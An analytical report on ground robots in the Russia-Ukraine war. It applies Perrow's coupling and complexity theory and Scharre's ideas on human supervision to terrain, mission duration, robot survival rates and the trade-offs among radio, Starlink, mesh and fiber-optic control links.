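# Ground Robots in Ukraine: How Terrain, Slow Movement and Jamming Affect Coupling and Human Control

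## Coupling, complexity and the ground robots of the war

A ground robot, or uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV), is a wheeled or tracked machine with no driver aboard. Ukraine and Russia have used thousands of them in the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022. The robots haul ammunition, water and food to forward positions, carry wounded soldiers back, lay and clear mines, and sometimes take part in attacks. A person nearly always steers the robot from a distance while watching video from its cameras, though software now drives some models along parts of a route. Commands and video travel over a control link, which may use radio, satellite or fiber-optic cable.

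Things constantly go wrong on these trips. A robot sinks into mud, a jammer drowns out the radio, or a mine takes off a wheel. How much harm follows depends largely on whether anyone has time to notice and respond. In the 1980s, the American sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents around that problem, working mainly from nuclear plants, chemical works, ships and aircraft. Its two measures, coupling and interactive complexity, also fit a robot on a supply run. They bear on whether slow movement over the ground leaves people time to correct errors or jamming pushes the robots toward working unsupervised, which is a practical question for both armies.

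### Normal accidents and component failures

*Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia summary of the theory, starts from the premise that people cannot build or run anything perfectly. Design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings can all fail, so engineers add alarms, backups and buffers. These usually work. Occasionally, though, two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that nobody who designed the system or trained its crew foresaw. The safeguards do not cover that combination, and the operators cannot make sense of what they see. If the parts also affect one another quickly, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow calls the result a normal accident, or system accident. By "normal" he means that such accidents follow from the structure of the system, though they may be very rare.

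Component failure accidents are far more common. In these, a part breaks and leads to consequences that the designers could have predicted. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book of that name, distinguishes the two types by whether the designers had anticipated the interaction between the failures. The size of the disaster is irrelevant. Perrow does not count the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed at least 4,000 people, or the Chernobyl explosion as normal accidents, because in both cases designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes.

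His model case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. The defense analyst Paul Scharre retells it in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which then shut off two pumps that kept the reactor's cooling water moving. Automatic safety devices stopped the turbines and started emergency pumps. But someone had left a valve in the emergency line closed, and a repair tag hanging from other equipment hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor overheated and dropped its control rods, which ended the chain reaction but left the core hot. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. Its indicator light failed too, so the operators did not know that the core was losing water.

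Scharre writes that all of this began within thirteen seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes. Meanwhile, they had to guess what was wrong in a control room with some 2,000 alarms and no way to tell which instruments to trust. Perrow adds that three of the four underlying failures had happened before, and that the staff would have handled any one of them easily. The operators made matters worse by cutting back the high-pressure water injection, as they had been trained to do. Over half the core melted. Nobody died, and the cleanup cost about a billion dollars.

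### The two axes

Coupling describes how directly and quickly a failure in one part of a system affects the next. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a patient-safety note on Perrow's book, explains that a tightly coupled process must finish within a certain time once it has started. Perrow lists several signs of tight coupling.

| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The process cannot wait | The process can wait |
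| Order of steps | Fixed | People can change it |
| Methods | Only one reaches the goal | Others exist |
| Slack in supplies, equipment and people | Little | Some to spare |
| Buffers and backups | Only those that designers built in | Others turn up by luck |
| Substitutes | Few, and planned beforehand | People find them as they go |

Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system affect one another in ways that designers did not plan or operators cannot see. It grows when parts sit close together, when one component serves several others, when feedback loops form, when controls interfere with each other, and when operators must rely on instruments instead of direct observation. A remotely driven robot has at least two of these features. The operator sees the ground only through a camera, and the same link usually carries both the commands and the video. When that link drops,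 the operator loses at once both the ability to steer and the video that might have shown what happened.

A shared component of this kind can lead to a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts that people had thought were independent. Scharre's example is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, whose engineers had prepared for earthquakes, floods and a loss of power. In 2011 one earthquake cut the plant off from the grid and sent waves more than 40 feet high over its 30-foot flood walls, flooding 12 of its 13 backup generators. A jammer that cuts off every robot on one radio band is a smaller event of the same kind.

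Perrow treats coupling and complexity as independent and charts them on separate axes. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, since everyone understands why it broke but nobody can stop the water. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Almost anything in it may interact with anything else, but another teacher can fill in for an absent one and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Assembly lines rank low on both measures, while nuclear plants and, in Perrow's judgment, military early-warning systems for missile attack rank high on both. He classes "military adventures" as complex but loosely coupled, presumably because a commander whose plan goes wrong can often wait, regroup or try another way.

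Perrow argues that an organization faces a dilemma when it runs a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling calls for central control, because responses must be immediate and only those at the top can see the whole system. Complexity calls for decentralized control, because only the people nearest the fault are likely to understand an unusual interaction of small failures. He saw no clear solution other than redesigning the system.

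Perrow's critics think he gave up on redesign too early. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept his two axes but reject his conclusion that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. They agree that extra safety devices add complexity and can themselves cause accidents, but engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or decouple its parts. Their best example is air traffic control, which is safe because its designers split the airspace into sectors that barely interact and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Perrow cites the same case, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. Both think people can change coupling, but they differ over how often people will accept the resulting loss of speed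 and efficiency.

Dulac and colleagues also note that scholars of "high reliability organizations", who hold that training and a strong safety culture can keep dangerous systems safe, drew much of their evidence from aircraft carriers in peacetime. Those crews can delay a landing, divert an aircraft or cancel flights in bad weather. In combat, the need for speed conflicts with safety and crews lose some of that slack, although the ship and its equipment are the same. Coupling therefore depends partly on the circumstances in which people use a machine. In war, an opposing army also looks for the interactions that will make a weapon fail, whereas everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, as Scharre points out.

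The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains the failures of military systems by the way armed forces acquire and develop software, rather than by Perrow's theory. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy extend Perrow's theory to AI systems in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*. They regard these systems as already complex and expect them to become tightly coupled once algorithms are everywhere and interact directly with one another. They think a normal accident is then only a matter of time. Most ground robots do not yet meet that condition. As long as a person drives each one, a human has to act between one machine's error and the next machine's response, which slows the chain of events.

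### How much damage a failing weapon can do

Perrow's axes help to show whether a failure will spread. They give little idea of how bad the outcome will be, and for weapons Scharre supplies that part. He defines damage potential as the amount of harm a system could do, if it began to behave wrongly, before a human operator could correct it. For a weapon it depends on five things:

- its inherent hazard, meaning how it is armed and against what sort of target;
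- the time between the failure and any corrective action;
- the speed at which it engages targets;
- the amount of ammunition it carries;
- its geographic reach.

Scharre contrasts an intercontinental bomber loaded with 40,000 pounds of ordnance with a small quadcopter that carries a pistol. If both chose their own targets, the bomber could do far more harm before anyone stopped it. How long a weapon flies and how wide an area it covers also matter, even when the warhead stays the same. He compares two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that a person has chosen. The Israeli Harpy circles for more than two and a half hours over a wide area and attacks whatever radar it finds. If both had the same flaw in recognizing targets, the Harpy would be much more likely to come across something it should not hit.

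Using many weapons of the same type adds a further risk, because a software flaw in one is probably present in all of them. Scharre therefore asks commanders to consider the damage that all of them could do at once. People also make mistakes, but thousands of people seldom make the same one at the same time.

Most ground robots rank low on this scale. A robot carrying 200 kilograms of water and batteries has little means of hurting anyone. One packed with explosives is extremely hazardous but can explode only once, while an armed robot can keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. All of them are slow and cover little ground compared with aircraft.

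### Link, supervision and speed of harm

People who argue about military robots often treat three separate questions as one: whether a robot depends on its communications link, whether a person supervises it, and how quickly its failures cause harm.

The less a robot can do when its link drops, the more it depends on that link. A remotely driven robot, which a person steers continuously from video, can do nothing useful without it. One with navigation software aboard might wait, turn back or carry on.

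Supervision means that somebody is watching the machine and can step in. Scharre distinguishes three levels. In semi-autonomous operation, the machine performs a task, then stops until a person approves the next one. Engineers call this having a human "in the loop". In supervised autonomy, the machine keeps going unless the person watching it intervenes, and the human is "on the loop". In full autonomy, or unsupervised operation, nobody can observe the machine and correct it in time. Remote driving involves more human control than any of these, because the software performs no task of its own. A robot can also change level during a mission. If the link fails and the software keeps driving, supervised autonomy becomes unsupervised operation without anyone deciding that it should.

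Coupling affects how quickly an error causes harm. The intervention window measures this as the time between the start of an error and the resulting harm, during which a person could still act. Good supervision does not guarantee a wide window. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car with a steering wheel for emergencies. In dense traffic at highway speed, the wheel gives an inattentive driver "merely the illusion of control", but in a slow car, an attentive driver can use it to prevent a disaster. The wheel is the same in both cases, but it is useful only if the window is long enough for the driver to act. His example of a household thermostat shows the reverse, since it runs unsupervised whenever the family is out, but a fault only makes the house uncomfortable.

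A robot can depend heavily on a link without being tightly coupled. In Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, Jorge Rivero, a former US Marine bomb disposal technician, describes working with a Talon robot in Afghanistan in 2013. The Talon could do nothing without its operator, and the link failed regularly, especially when a building or a ditch came between them. Lost links ended more of his team's missions than any other fault. But a Talon that lost its link stayed where it was. It showed signs of loose coupling, because a motionless robot does not set off the bomb or disable other equipment, and the team still had another way to do the job.

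That other way was for the team leader to walk up and disarm the bomb by hand, which is what the robot was there to prevent. Slack of this kind can put people in danger. The amount of slack also depends on the load. If a robot stalls with a crate of water, the delivery is late, but a bleeding soldier aboard may die if the same stall delays treatment. Coupling therefore has to be judged for each mission rather than for the robot in general.

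### The kill zone and the robots it produced

Ukrainian brigades turned to ground robots because they could no longer drive to their own front line. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, attributes this to the growing number of Russian FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using video from an onboard camera. These drones have helped create a kill zone, a strip on both sides of the front where aerial drones find and strike almost anything that moves. Trucks and armored vehicles can no longer resupply, relieve or evacuate troops there as they did earlier in the war. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Becoming Battlefield Platforms* puts the zone's depth at 10 to 15 kilometers in some sectors, while The Insider's *Robots in arms* puts it at dozens of kilometers on each side.

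*Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how the kill zone changed supply. Large trucks unload in the rear, and soldiers move the goods onto pickups, then onto all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally onto their own backs. Every transfer cuts the load and creates a pattern that Russian reconnaissance can spot. Some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometers to reach or leave a position. The drones that create the kill zone also force units to scatter and dig in, so they need more batteries, jammers and building material. Robots took over the stretch between the last place a vehicle can reach at tolerable risk and the positions beyond it.

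A shortage of soldiers also pushed Ukraine toward ground robots. The Insider links the shortage to failures of mobilization and to desertion, and adds that the compensation Ukraine pays for one fallen soldier, 15 million hryvnias or about $340,000, would cover buying and deploying around 35 robots.

Most of these machines are small. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Ground Drones Are Ushering in a New Era* lists models ranging from the 22-kilogram Bombetel-M to the 2.2-ton Protector. The widely used Termit, a tracked platform that looks like a small tank without a turret, weighs 280 kilograms. According to the Modern War Institute, Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before. In August 2026, LB.ua's *Defence Ministry* (2026) reported that more than 22,000 were under contract for that year, fewer than the 25,000 the ministry had planned to order by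 the end of June.

Supply and evacuation are also what robots currently do best. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that navigating a battlefield takes a great deal of computing. Engineers can put the computer on the robot, which makes the robot more expensive and complicated, or keep it elsewhere and send the results over a link that the enemy can attack. RAND considers this a serious obstacle for robots that fight as infantry and a smaller one for robots that haul supplies.

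### How many missions, and of what kind

Ukraine's Defense Ministry counted 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026. The monthly figure passed 14,000 in May and 25,000 in August, and reached 31,398 in October, or about a thousand a day. November set another record with 31,769, which brought the total for the first eleven months of the year to 203,019, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. Aerial drones still fly far more missions. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, reported that they carried out over 437,000 combat missions in June, according to Censor.NET's *UAVs carried out more than 437,000 combat missions in June*, while ground robots completed 16,664 missions.

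The ground totals come from a reward scheme. A unit records each successful mission in Delta, the army's battlefield-management software, and specialists from the state defense-technology cluster Brave1 check the entry. The unit then earns points that it can spend on equipment, so it has a good reason to report every mission it completes. Some of the growth may also reflect more units taking part, since Bidochko counted 117 units using ground robots in January and 230 in May. A bigger gap is that the totals leave out robots that sank, burned or lost their link on the way, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

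The number of missions does give an idea of how often rare failures could occur. Scharre stresses that even very unlikely failures become close to certain when a system runs often enough. At October's pace, an unlucky combination of events that arises once in 10,000 missions would occur about three times a month.

Russia's use is harder to judge. The Insider cites 32 Russian models, at least 20 with documented combat use, but visual evidence collected up to April 2026 showed only 71 Russian robots lost against 207 Ukrainian ones, which suggests a much smaller effort. Ukrainian claims since then suggest a larger one, but they are inconsistent. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports both the figure in its title and the Ukrainian General Staff's tally of 3,213 for the entire period since 2022.

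The division of work among tasks is also less clear than the totals suggest. Volodymyr Rovenskyi, an officer in the Ukrainian command responsible for uncrewed systems, gave army-wide figures at an event in July 2025: 47 percent for supply and evacuation, 25 percent for engineering tasks such as minelaying, 12 percent for combat, and the rest for special purposes. UNITED24 Media reports these as shares of the robots, but The Insider, almost a year later, gives the same 47 and 25 percent as shares of missions. The shares are very different in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a whole battalion of ground robots. Bidochko puts supply and evacuation there at roughly 95 percent of tasks and combat at 2 percent.

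The gap may be partly because the sources counted different things. A cargo robot can make many trips if it survives, but a robot that carries a bomb makes only one, so a fleet with many specialized machines could still spend most of its trips on supply. The figures also come from different dates, and one brigade may not be representative of the army. Farrell describes the vast majority of missions in late 2026 as simple supply runs, which is closer to the brigade's figures than to Rovenskyi's.

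The ministry's monthly totals cannot answer the question, because LB.ua and UNITED24 Media both describe them as counts of supply and evacuation missions, which would exclude combat and minelaying. If the whole army's missions were split in the same proportions as the 3rd Assault Brigade's, it would have carried out about 660 combat missions in October alongside its 31,398 supply and evacuation missions.

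## Terrain and speed: how much time there is to correct an error

Ground robots have to cross the shell craters, clay, undergrowth and ruins that aerial drones fly over. Bidochko writes that models that do well on test ranges are often not used on their hardest ground until combat, and that a robot suited to a town may fail in dense woodland. How long the crew has to deal with an obstacle depends partly on the ground and partly on whether a Russian drone is nearby.

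### What stops a robot

After rain, Ukraine's heavy black soil clogs a robot's running gear and can leave it stuck, according to a commander in the 108th Separate Assault Battalion quoted in Euromaidan Press' *“Future of war” meets Ukraine’s black soil*. He also complains of overheating electronics and weak components, and says many models fail on their first mission. Combat routes are longer than test routes, so they strain the machine for longer. The Modern War Institute notes that mud and rough ground wear out the tracks and motors even of robots that get through.

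Villages add hazards of their own. In CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline*, Eugene, a company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade, says that electric cables, debris and abandoned power lines tangle in the robots' running gear.

An operator may not see such things coming. Rivero, the former bomb technician, once spent nearly forty minutes inching his Talon down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan. None of the robot's four cameras gave a clear view from above of what the tracks were about to hit, so every few meters he stopped, switched between the grainy feeds and tried to work out the shape of the ground. Poor video also limits the speed of Ukrainian robots, and dirt on the lens makes the picture worse. The Insider describes a winter evacuation in which the wounded soldiers aboard cleared mud and ice from the robot's camera.

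### Stopping instead of falling

A ground robot that loses power stops where it is, whereas a quadcopter that loses power at a height of 100 meters hits the ground about five seconds later, leaving its pilot almost no time to respond. The stopped robot does not fall on anyone, and the robot behind it can often go around. If its cameras still work, the crew can study the ground, reverse, try another angle or ask for help.

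People unconnected with the crew sometimes help a robot that is stuck or blocked. In December 2025, a robot on its way to fetch a soldier in Vovchansk became trapped in a deep, snow-covered crater. Soldiers from a nearby mortar unit pushed it out, and it then brought the man back, according to Militarnyi's *After 275 Days on Position, Soldier Evacuated from Vovchansk by Ground Drone*. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border*, reports that two local people on bicycles hauled a robot out with a rope. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian civilian risks life to clear path for frontline ground robotic drone* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a resident cleared an obstacle so that a National Guard robot could continue its mission. These people were backups who turned up by luck, which Perrow lists among the signs of loose coupling.

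Some units prepare for breakdowns. Engineers in Eugene's company welded a hook to a Termit, named it "Mr. Hook" and use it to recover stranded robots. In one recovery described by CEPA, the crew was returning from a supply run when they spotted a robot that had broken down on the road earlier. It weighed about 120 kilograms, or nearly 270 with its load. The driver of Mr. Hook needed several attempts to latch on, and then both robots returned to the van. The 93rd Mechanized Brigade has also built towing robots, according to The Insider. Levytska (2026), in *Ukrainian troops post video of damaged ground robot being evacuated*, reports that the 25th Brigade retrieved a damaged robot from the outskirts of Pokrovsk after it failed to reach its destination.

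Such stories probably make recovery look easier than it is, since units tend to film and publish their successes. A robot that gets stuck in a crater and is later burned by a drone is less likely to be reported. The mortar soldiers and the resident also had to step into the open. Using another robot to tow avoids exposing people, but it puts a second machine on the same dangerous road.

### How long a mission takes

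According to Bidochko, supply and evacuation routes through the kill zone are now 15 or 20 kilometers long, sometimes longer, and robots typically travel at up to 15 kilometers per hour. LB.ua's *Ударні НРК на фронті* (2026) describes a 20-kilometer supply route. At a steady 10 kilometers per hour, a robot would cover it in two hours. *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'* (Indyukhova, 2026) describes a delivery, observed by a reporter, that a crew on the Kupiansk front also expected to take two hours.

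Many missions take much longer. In March 2026, a Bizon robot went to fetch a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk along a route that commanders considered too exposed and too heavily mined for an ordinary vehicle. It traveled about 12 kilometers each way, and Bidochko says the trip took 12 hours in total. Its average speed, including stops, was about 2 kilometers per hour, less than half of walking pace. According to ArmyInform's *Paratroopers rescued a severely wounded comrade near Pokrovsk* (2026), the crew talked with the soldier over an intercom in the robot's capsule until an FPV drone struck and the line went silent, but the robot still brought him out alive.

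Routine work is slow too. A soldier quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said that his unit used one Termit for 18 supply sorties in a month and that it spent 88.5 hours on the move. That is an average of 4.9 hours per sortie. Evacuations often take longer:

- A robot of the Spartan Brigade needed seven hours to bring out two wounded soldiers in the Pokrovsk sector, because mud, mines and FPV drones slowed it down, according to Ukrinform's *National Guard shows ground robot evacuating wounded soldiers in Pokrovsk sector*.
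- A Termit of the 33rd Mechanized Brigade worked for more than ten hours, first delivering equipment and then evacuating three soldiers, as ArmyInform's *One for three* (2025) reports.
- In the 57th Brigade, a single evacuation can take 15 to 20 hours without counting preparation, its repair battalion's commander says in Ukrinform's *Evacuation Under Fire*.

Driving accounts for only part of this time. According to Militarnyi's *UGV Armored Pod Rescued Wounded Soldier During Evacuation at Frontline*, the First Separate Medical Battalion reported that one of its evacuations lasted 3 hours and 25 minutes at an average speed of 18 kilometers per hour. But a drone hit the robot about 4 kilometers into the 29-kilometer return journey, so it had covered about 33 kilometers, which would take less than two hours at that speed. The battalion's average probably leaves out the time the robot spent standing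 still. The same seems true of its better-known 64-kilometer evacuation. Ukrinform's *AFU use robotic complex to evacuate wounded soldier from enemy-controlled territory* gives a time of just under six hours and an average speed of 13 kilometers per hour.

A slow mission leaves time for small corrections. If a sortie takes five hours, the crew can spend ten minutes backing out of a rut without upsetting the plan. But the long hours also wear out the crew, who may be too tired to use that time well. Operators in the 57th Brigade prepare the robots as well as drive them, and their battalion commander says they sometimes stay on their feet for nearly two days, with two or three hours of rest.

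### How long a robot survives

Eugene compares FPV drones with ground robots and notes that an FPV drone can reach its target within minutes. Russian drones destroy most of the ground robots that Ukraine loses, according to the Modern War Institute. Mines destroy others.

The sources disagree about how easily a drone pilot can find a robot. RAND considers robots harder to detect than crewed vehicles because they sit lower, and Eugene adds that their electric motors give off little heat. The Insider reports that robots give off considerable heat and, in cold weather, show up as bright red targets on surveillance equipment. Both accounts may be right, because a robot can be cooler than a truck and still stand out against frozen ground.

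Survival figures depend heavily on place and date. Near Pokrovsk, a supply robot lasted two sorties on average, according to The Insider. In August 2026, a commander in the Khartiia corps said that robots around Kupiansk once completed 12 to 15 missions but now last three or four, which he blamed on FPV drones and mines (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”*). InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026) also gives three to four missions, for active sectors in general, but this figure adds little independent support because it too comes from an interview with a Khartiia officer.

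These lifespans imply very different risks. If every mission were equally dangerous, and the count included the one on which the robot was lost, a lifespan of two missions would mean a 50 percent chance of loss per mission. Three or four missions would mean 25 to 33 percent, and 12 to 15 would mean 7 or 8 percent. A robot with a 50 percent chance of loss per sortie would survive 18 sorties only about once in 260,000 attempts, so the Termit that made 18 in a month almost certainly worked somewhere safer than Pokrovsk.

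In late 2025, Maksym Vasylchenko, who runs the Termit's manufacturer, Tencore, said that one brigade had reported losing two to five ground robots a day, according to Bidochko. At that rate, the brigade would lose 207 robots in six to fifteen weeks, as many as visual evidence showed all Ukrainian forces had lost up to April 2026. If the brigade's report is accurate, the visual count misses most losses.

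Some officers give worse odds for particular conditions. One told the Lowy Institute that drones and rough terrain sometimes keep four out of five robots from reaching their destination. Eugene once helped guide a robot carrying a casualty across 1.7 kilometers of the kill zone. The trip took two and a half hours because the satellite connection kept dropping. He thinks 95 out of 100 such missions would fail. This is a guess about a bad case, but it fits the general pattern that a robot is in more danger the longer it stays in the open.

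### What an hour in the open costs

To illustrate the effect of time, suppose that the risk of losing a robot is the same in every hour and that the robot survives a two-hour crossing 70 percent of the time. Its chance of surviving one hour is the square root of 0.70, or about 84 percent, because surviving two hours means surviving one hour twice in a row. For a crossing of *t* hours, the chance of survival is 0.70 raised to the power *t*/2.

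| Time in the open | Chance of survival in the illustration |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% |
| 2 hours | 70% |
| 4.9 hours, the Termit's average sortie | 42% |
| 12 hours, the length of the Bizon evacuation | 12% |

A supply robot also has to come back. If the drive takes two hours each way, it completes the round trip 49 percent of the time and lasts about two trips on average, much like the robots near Pokrovsk. At twice the speed, it returns 70 percent of the time and lasts a little over three. These figures assume a 70 percent chance of surviving two hours of driving, so the match with Pokrovsk is a coincidence, but they show how much a crew could gain from speed.

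The actual risk changes with the weather, the time of day and the distance from Russian positions. A hit does not always destroy the robot, as the Bizon evacuation showed. In February 2026, another robot of the same brigade took a direct hit near Pokrovsk and still completed a six-hour evacuation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Direct hit didn't stop it* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian ground drone takes direct FPV hit* (2026) adds that it carried two wounded soldiers over muddy, rutted ground. Armor can thus let a crew continue a mission after a hit, but Bidochko points out that it also adds weight, heat and cost. Ukraine has mostly chosen lighter robots that it can replace quickly, accepting that it will lose more of them.

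The kill zone is also getting deeper. In the Donbas, reconnaissance and strike drones are now constantly present out to 30 kilometers, about twice the earlier depth, according to Pulitzer Center's *Killzone Donbas* (2026). At 10 kilometers per hour, a robot would need three hours to cross it instead of one and a half. If the hourly risk stayed the same, its chance of getting across would fall from 77 to 59 percent.

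### Driving faster, waiting and choosing a route

Driving faster gives drones less time to find the robot, but it also gives the operator less time to avoid a crater. At 10 kilometers per hour, a robot covers 10 meters in 3.6 seconds. If the operator first notices the crater at that distance, they have only 3.6 seconds to intervene, and any delay in the video shortens that time. At 20 kilometers per hour, they have 1.8 seconds, and the robot needs more room to stop.

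The medical battalion's crew tried to outrun a drone they detected shortly after loading the wounded soldier. Their robot reached as much as 38 kilometers per hour, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone rescue mission hit mid-operation*, but the drone hit it on the second attempt. Even at top speed, the 4 kilometers the robot covered before the strike would have taken more than six minutes. That is enough time for an operator to correct dozens of steering errors, but the crew still could not escape the drone. The armored capsule protected the soldier, and a neighboring unit came to fetch him.

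The crew that Indyukhova visited near Kupiansk did the opposite. Enemy drones were already circling 5 kilometers away as soldiers loaded a supply robot they called "Dream". Halfway along the route, Dream stopped because someone had sighted a combat drone. About an hour later a drone or another weapon hit it, and the people at the control point watched the cargo catch fire. The robot's commander said mechanics could probably repair it. The night's other deliveries arrived. An hour would have been enough to deal with a rut or a fallen cable, but waiting did not save the load from an enemy who was hunting for the robot.

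Crews can reduce the danger by choosing when to travel. Snow, rain and fog keep many drones away, so the 57th Brigade welcomes bad weather for evacuations. But the same weather can make a robot more likely to get stuck, because rain turns black soil into mud and snow can hide craters, as it did at Vovchansk.

Crews can also change the route, though terrain often limits this. Eugene's sector has only two usable roads, and Russian drones patrol both. Other crews have more routes but don't use them. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* cites an account of supply crews who drove the same route for half a year, which made it easy for FPV pilots to wait for them. Perrow associates loose coupling with a choice of methods, and a crew with two watched roads has almost no such choice, even if its robot moves slowly.

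Slow movement thus gives crews more time to correct their own mistakes, but it also exposes the robot to attack for longer. This trade-off is sharpest when a robot gets stuck within reach of Russian drones. An extra hour in a crater gives the crew time to organize a tow, but at the hourly risk assumed above, the crew also has a 16 percent chance of losing the robot before the tow arrives.

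## The control link and the operator's distance from the robot

Slow movement gives a crew time to correct errors only while they can see the robot's surroundings and send it commands. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, considers communication the hardest problem with ground robots and the vehicles themselves fairly simple, according to Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*. Hills, houses and tree lines block the signal when a ground robot drives behind them, while an aerial drone usually has a clear path to its pilot's antenna.

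### Six kinds of link

A direct radio link connects the robot to the operator's console without a relay. It works best when the two antennas have a clear line of sight, which is rare when both are close to the ground. Burukin, a Ukrainian developer quoted by Pultarova in *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots*, puts the range between two points on the ground at a couple of kilometers. Some small robots have a shorter range. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s Ark Robotics UGV used in NATO's Crystal Arrow exercise* that the maker of the 12-kilogram Ark-1 puts its range at 500 meters where satellite navigation is unavailable.

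An aerial relay extends the range by lifting one antenna. Even on flat ground, the horizon is only about 3.6 kilometers away from a height of 1 meter, but about 44 kilometers away from 150 meters. Burukin's team flies a signal repeater at that height on a tethered drone and says it reaches more than 40 kilometers. If the drone has to land, every robot that depends on the relay loses its link.

In a mesh network, radios pass on one another's signals, so a command can travel around a hill in several hops. The 92nd Assault Brigade's robot company typically gets a range of about 7 kilometers from its mesh, or 30 when a small aircraft carries a transmitter, according to CEPA. The company sometimes sends a robot called the "bicycle penetrator" ahead of the others as a relay. The manufacturer Bravo Dynamics expects a range of up to 80 kilometers from its prototype Phantom 3.0 radios, according to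 UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Unveils New Battlefield Internet That Keeps Ground Robots Online*. If the radios form a single chain, one dead battery can cut off everything beyond it.

A robot can also carry a modem for LTE, the mobile network that phones use. The operator can then sit anywhere with an internet connection, but the robot has to stay within range of a working mast. The communications blogger Stepanets (2026), in *How Can MANET Reduce Dependence on Starlink?*, points out that LTE networks already exist in many places but that each covers only a limited area.

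Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, largely removes the limit on how far an operator can be from the robot. Ark Robotics' staff told Rozouvan that they could drive an Ark-1 in Latvia from Kyiv. But the robot's terminal needs a clear view of the sky. Tree canopy, cloud and rain weaken the signal, and shaking on rough ground can make the terminal malfunction. At a NATO exercise in Latvia in May 2026, a soldier operating a robot reported that dense foliage quickly degraded its Starlink link, according to Developments Today's summary of reporting by Breaking Defense. Eugene, the company commander in the 92nd, adds that a terminal needs GPS to locate itself and connect to the satellites. Losing satellite navigation can therefore cut the control link too.

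A fiber-optic cable unrolls behind the robot and carries commands and video as light. Nobody can jam it, and it works behind a hill as well as in the open. Brave1 tested seven cable-controlled robots in the spring of 2025. *Unmanned Ground Vehicles Controlled Via Fiber Optic Cables Being Tested By Ukraine* (Altman, 2025) reports that Brave1 thought them better suited to attacks than to supply, because robots going back and forth on the same route could tangle their cables. Rocks and plants also snag the cables, and RAND notes that a blast, shrapnel or rough ground can cut them. Moving the robot won't reconnect a cut cable, though it may restore a radio signal that has faded behind a house. By December 2025, Ukrainian developers had fitted a robot called Bambetel with a cable and a backup radio, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian ground robot Bambetel upgraded with fibre-optic communications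 system* (2025). Bambetel can drive up to 20 kilometers, though its cable may be shorter than that.

### Driving by video

The operator always steers from a picture that is slightly out of date. The effect depends on how many frames the camera sends each second and on the delay, the total time for a picture to reach the operator and a command to travel back. A robot moving at 10 kilometers per hour travels 2.8 meters during each second of delay.

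| Distance the robot moves | At 10 km/h | At 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Between frames, at 30 frames a second | 0.09 m | 0.19 m |
| Between frames, at 10 frames a second | 0.28 m | 0.56 m |
| During a one-second delay | 2.8 m | 5.6 m |
| During a two-second delay | 5.6 m | 11.1 m |

Even at 10 frames a second, the distance the robot travels between frames is small compared with a shell crater. Delay is a much more serious problem. If a crater first becomes visible 10 meters ahead, a one-second delay cuts the operator's time to react from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds at 10 kilometers per hour, and from 1.8 to 0.8 seconds at 20. With a two-second delay at 20 kilometers per hour, the robot is in the crater before any command sent in response can arrive.

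A poor picture can delay the operator as much as a late one. If blur hides the crater until the robot is 5 meters away, the operator loses 1.8 seconds at 10 kilometers per hour. As many as 200,000 Starlink terminals share the satellites' capacity over Ukraine, according to Pultarova's sources, and a terminal on a robot may get only 10 megabits a second. Andriy Dovbenko, who runs a Ukrainian technology network, says this limits robots to about 10 kilometers per hour, and that they need at least 20. Ten megabits a second is enough to stream a high-definition film, so the difficulty probably comes from sending several camera views at once over a connection that keeps varying. More capacity would not make 20 kilometers per hour safe if the delay stayed the same.

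Sofia, a co-founder of the start-up Lanka Robotics, says in TechUkraine's *Lanka Robotics* that a delay of one or two seconds can be enough to lose a robot. She is selling a remedy, but the distance a fast-moving robot covers in that time supports her claim. The 92nd's engineers have written their own software to shorten the delay. A crew can also drive a few meters, stop and wait for a fresh picture. This prevents collisions caused by the delay but keeps the robot in the open for longer.

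### A casualty run of 1.7 kilometers

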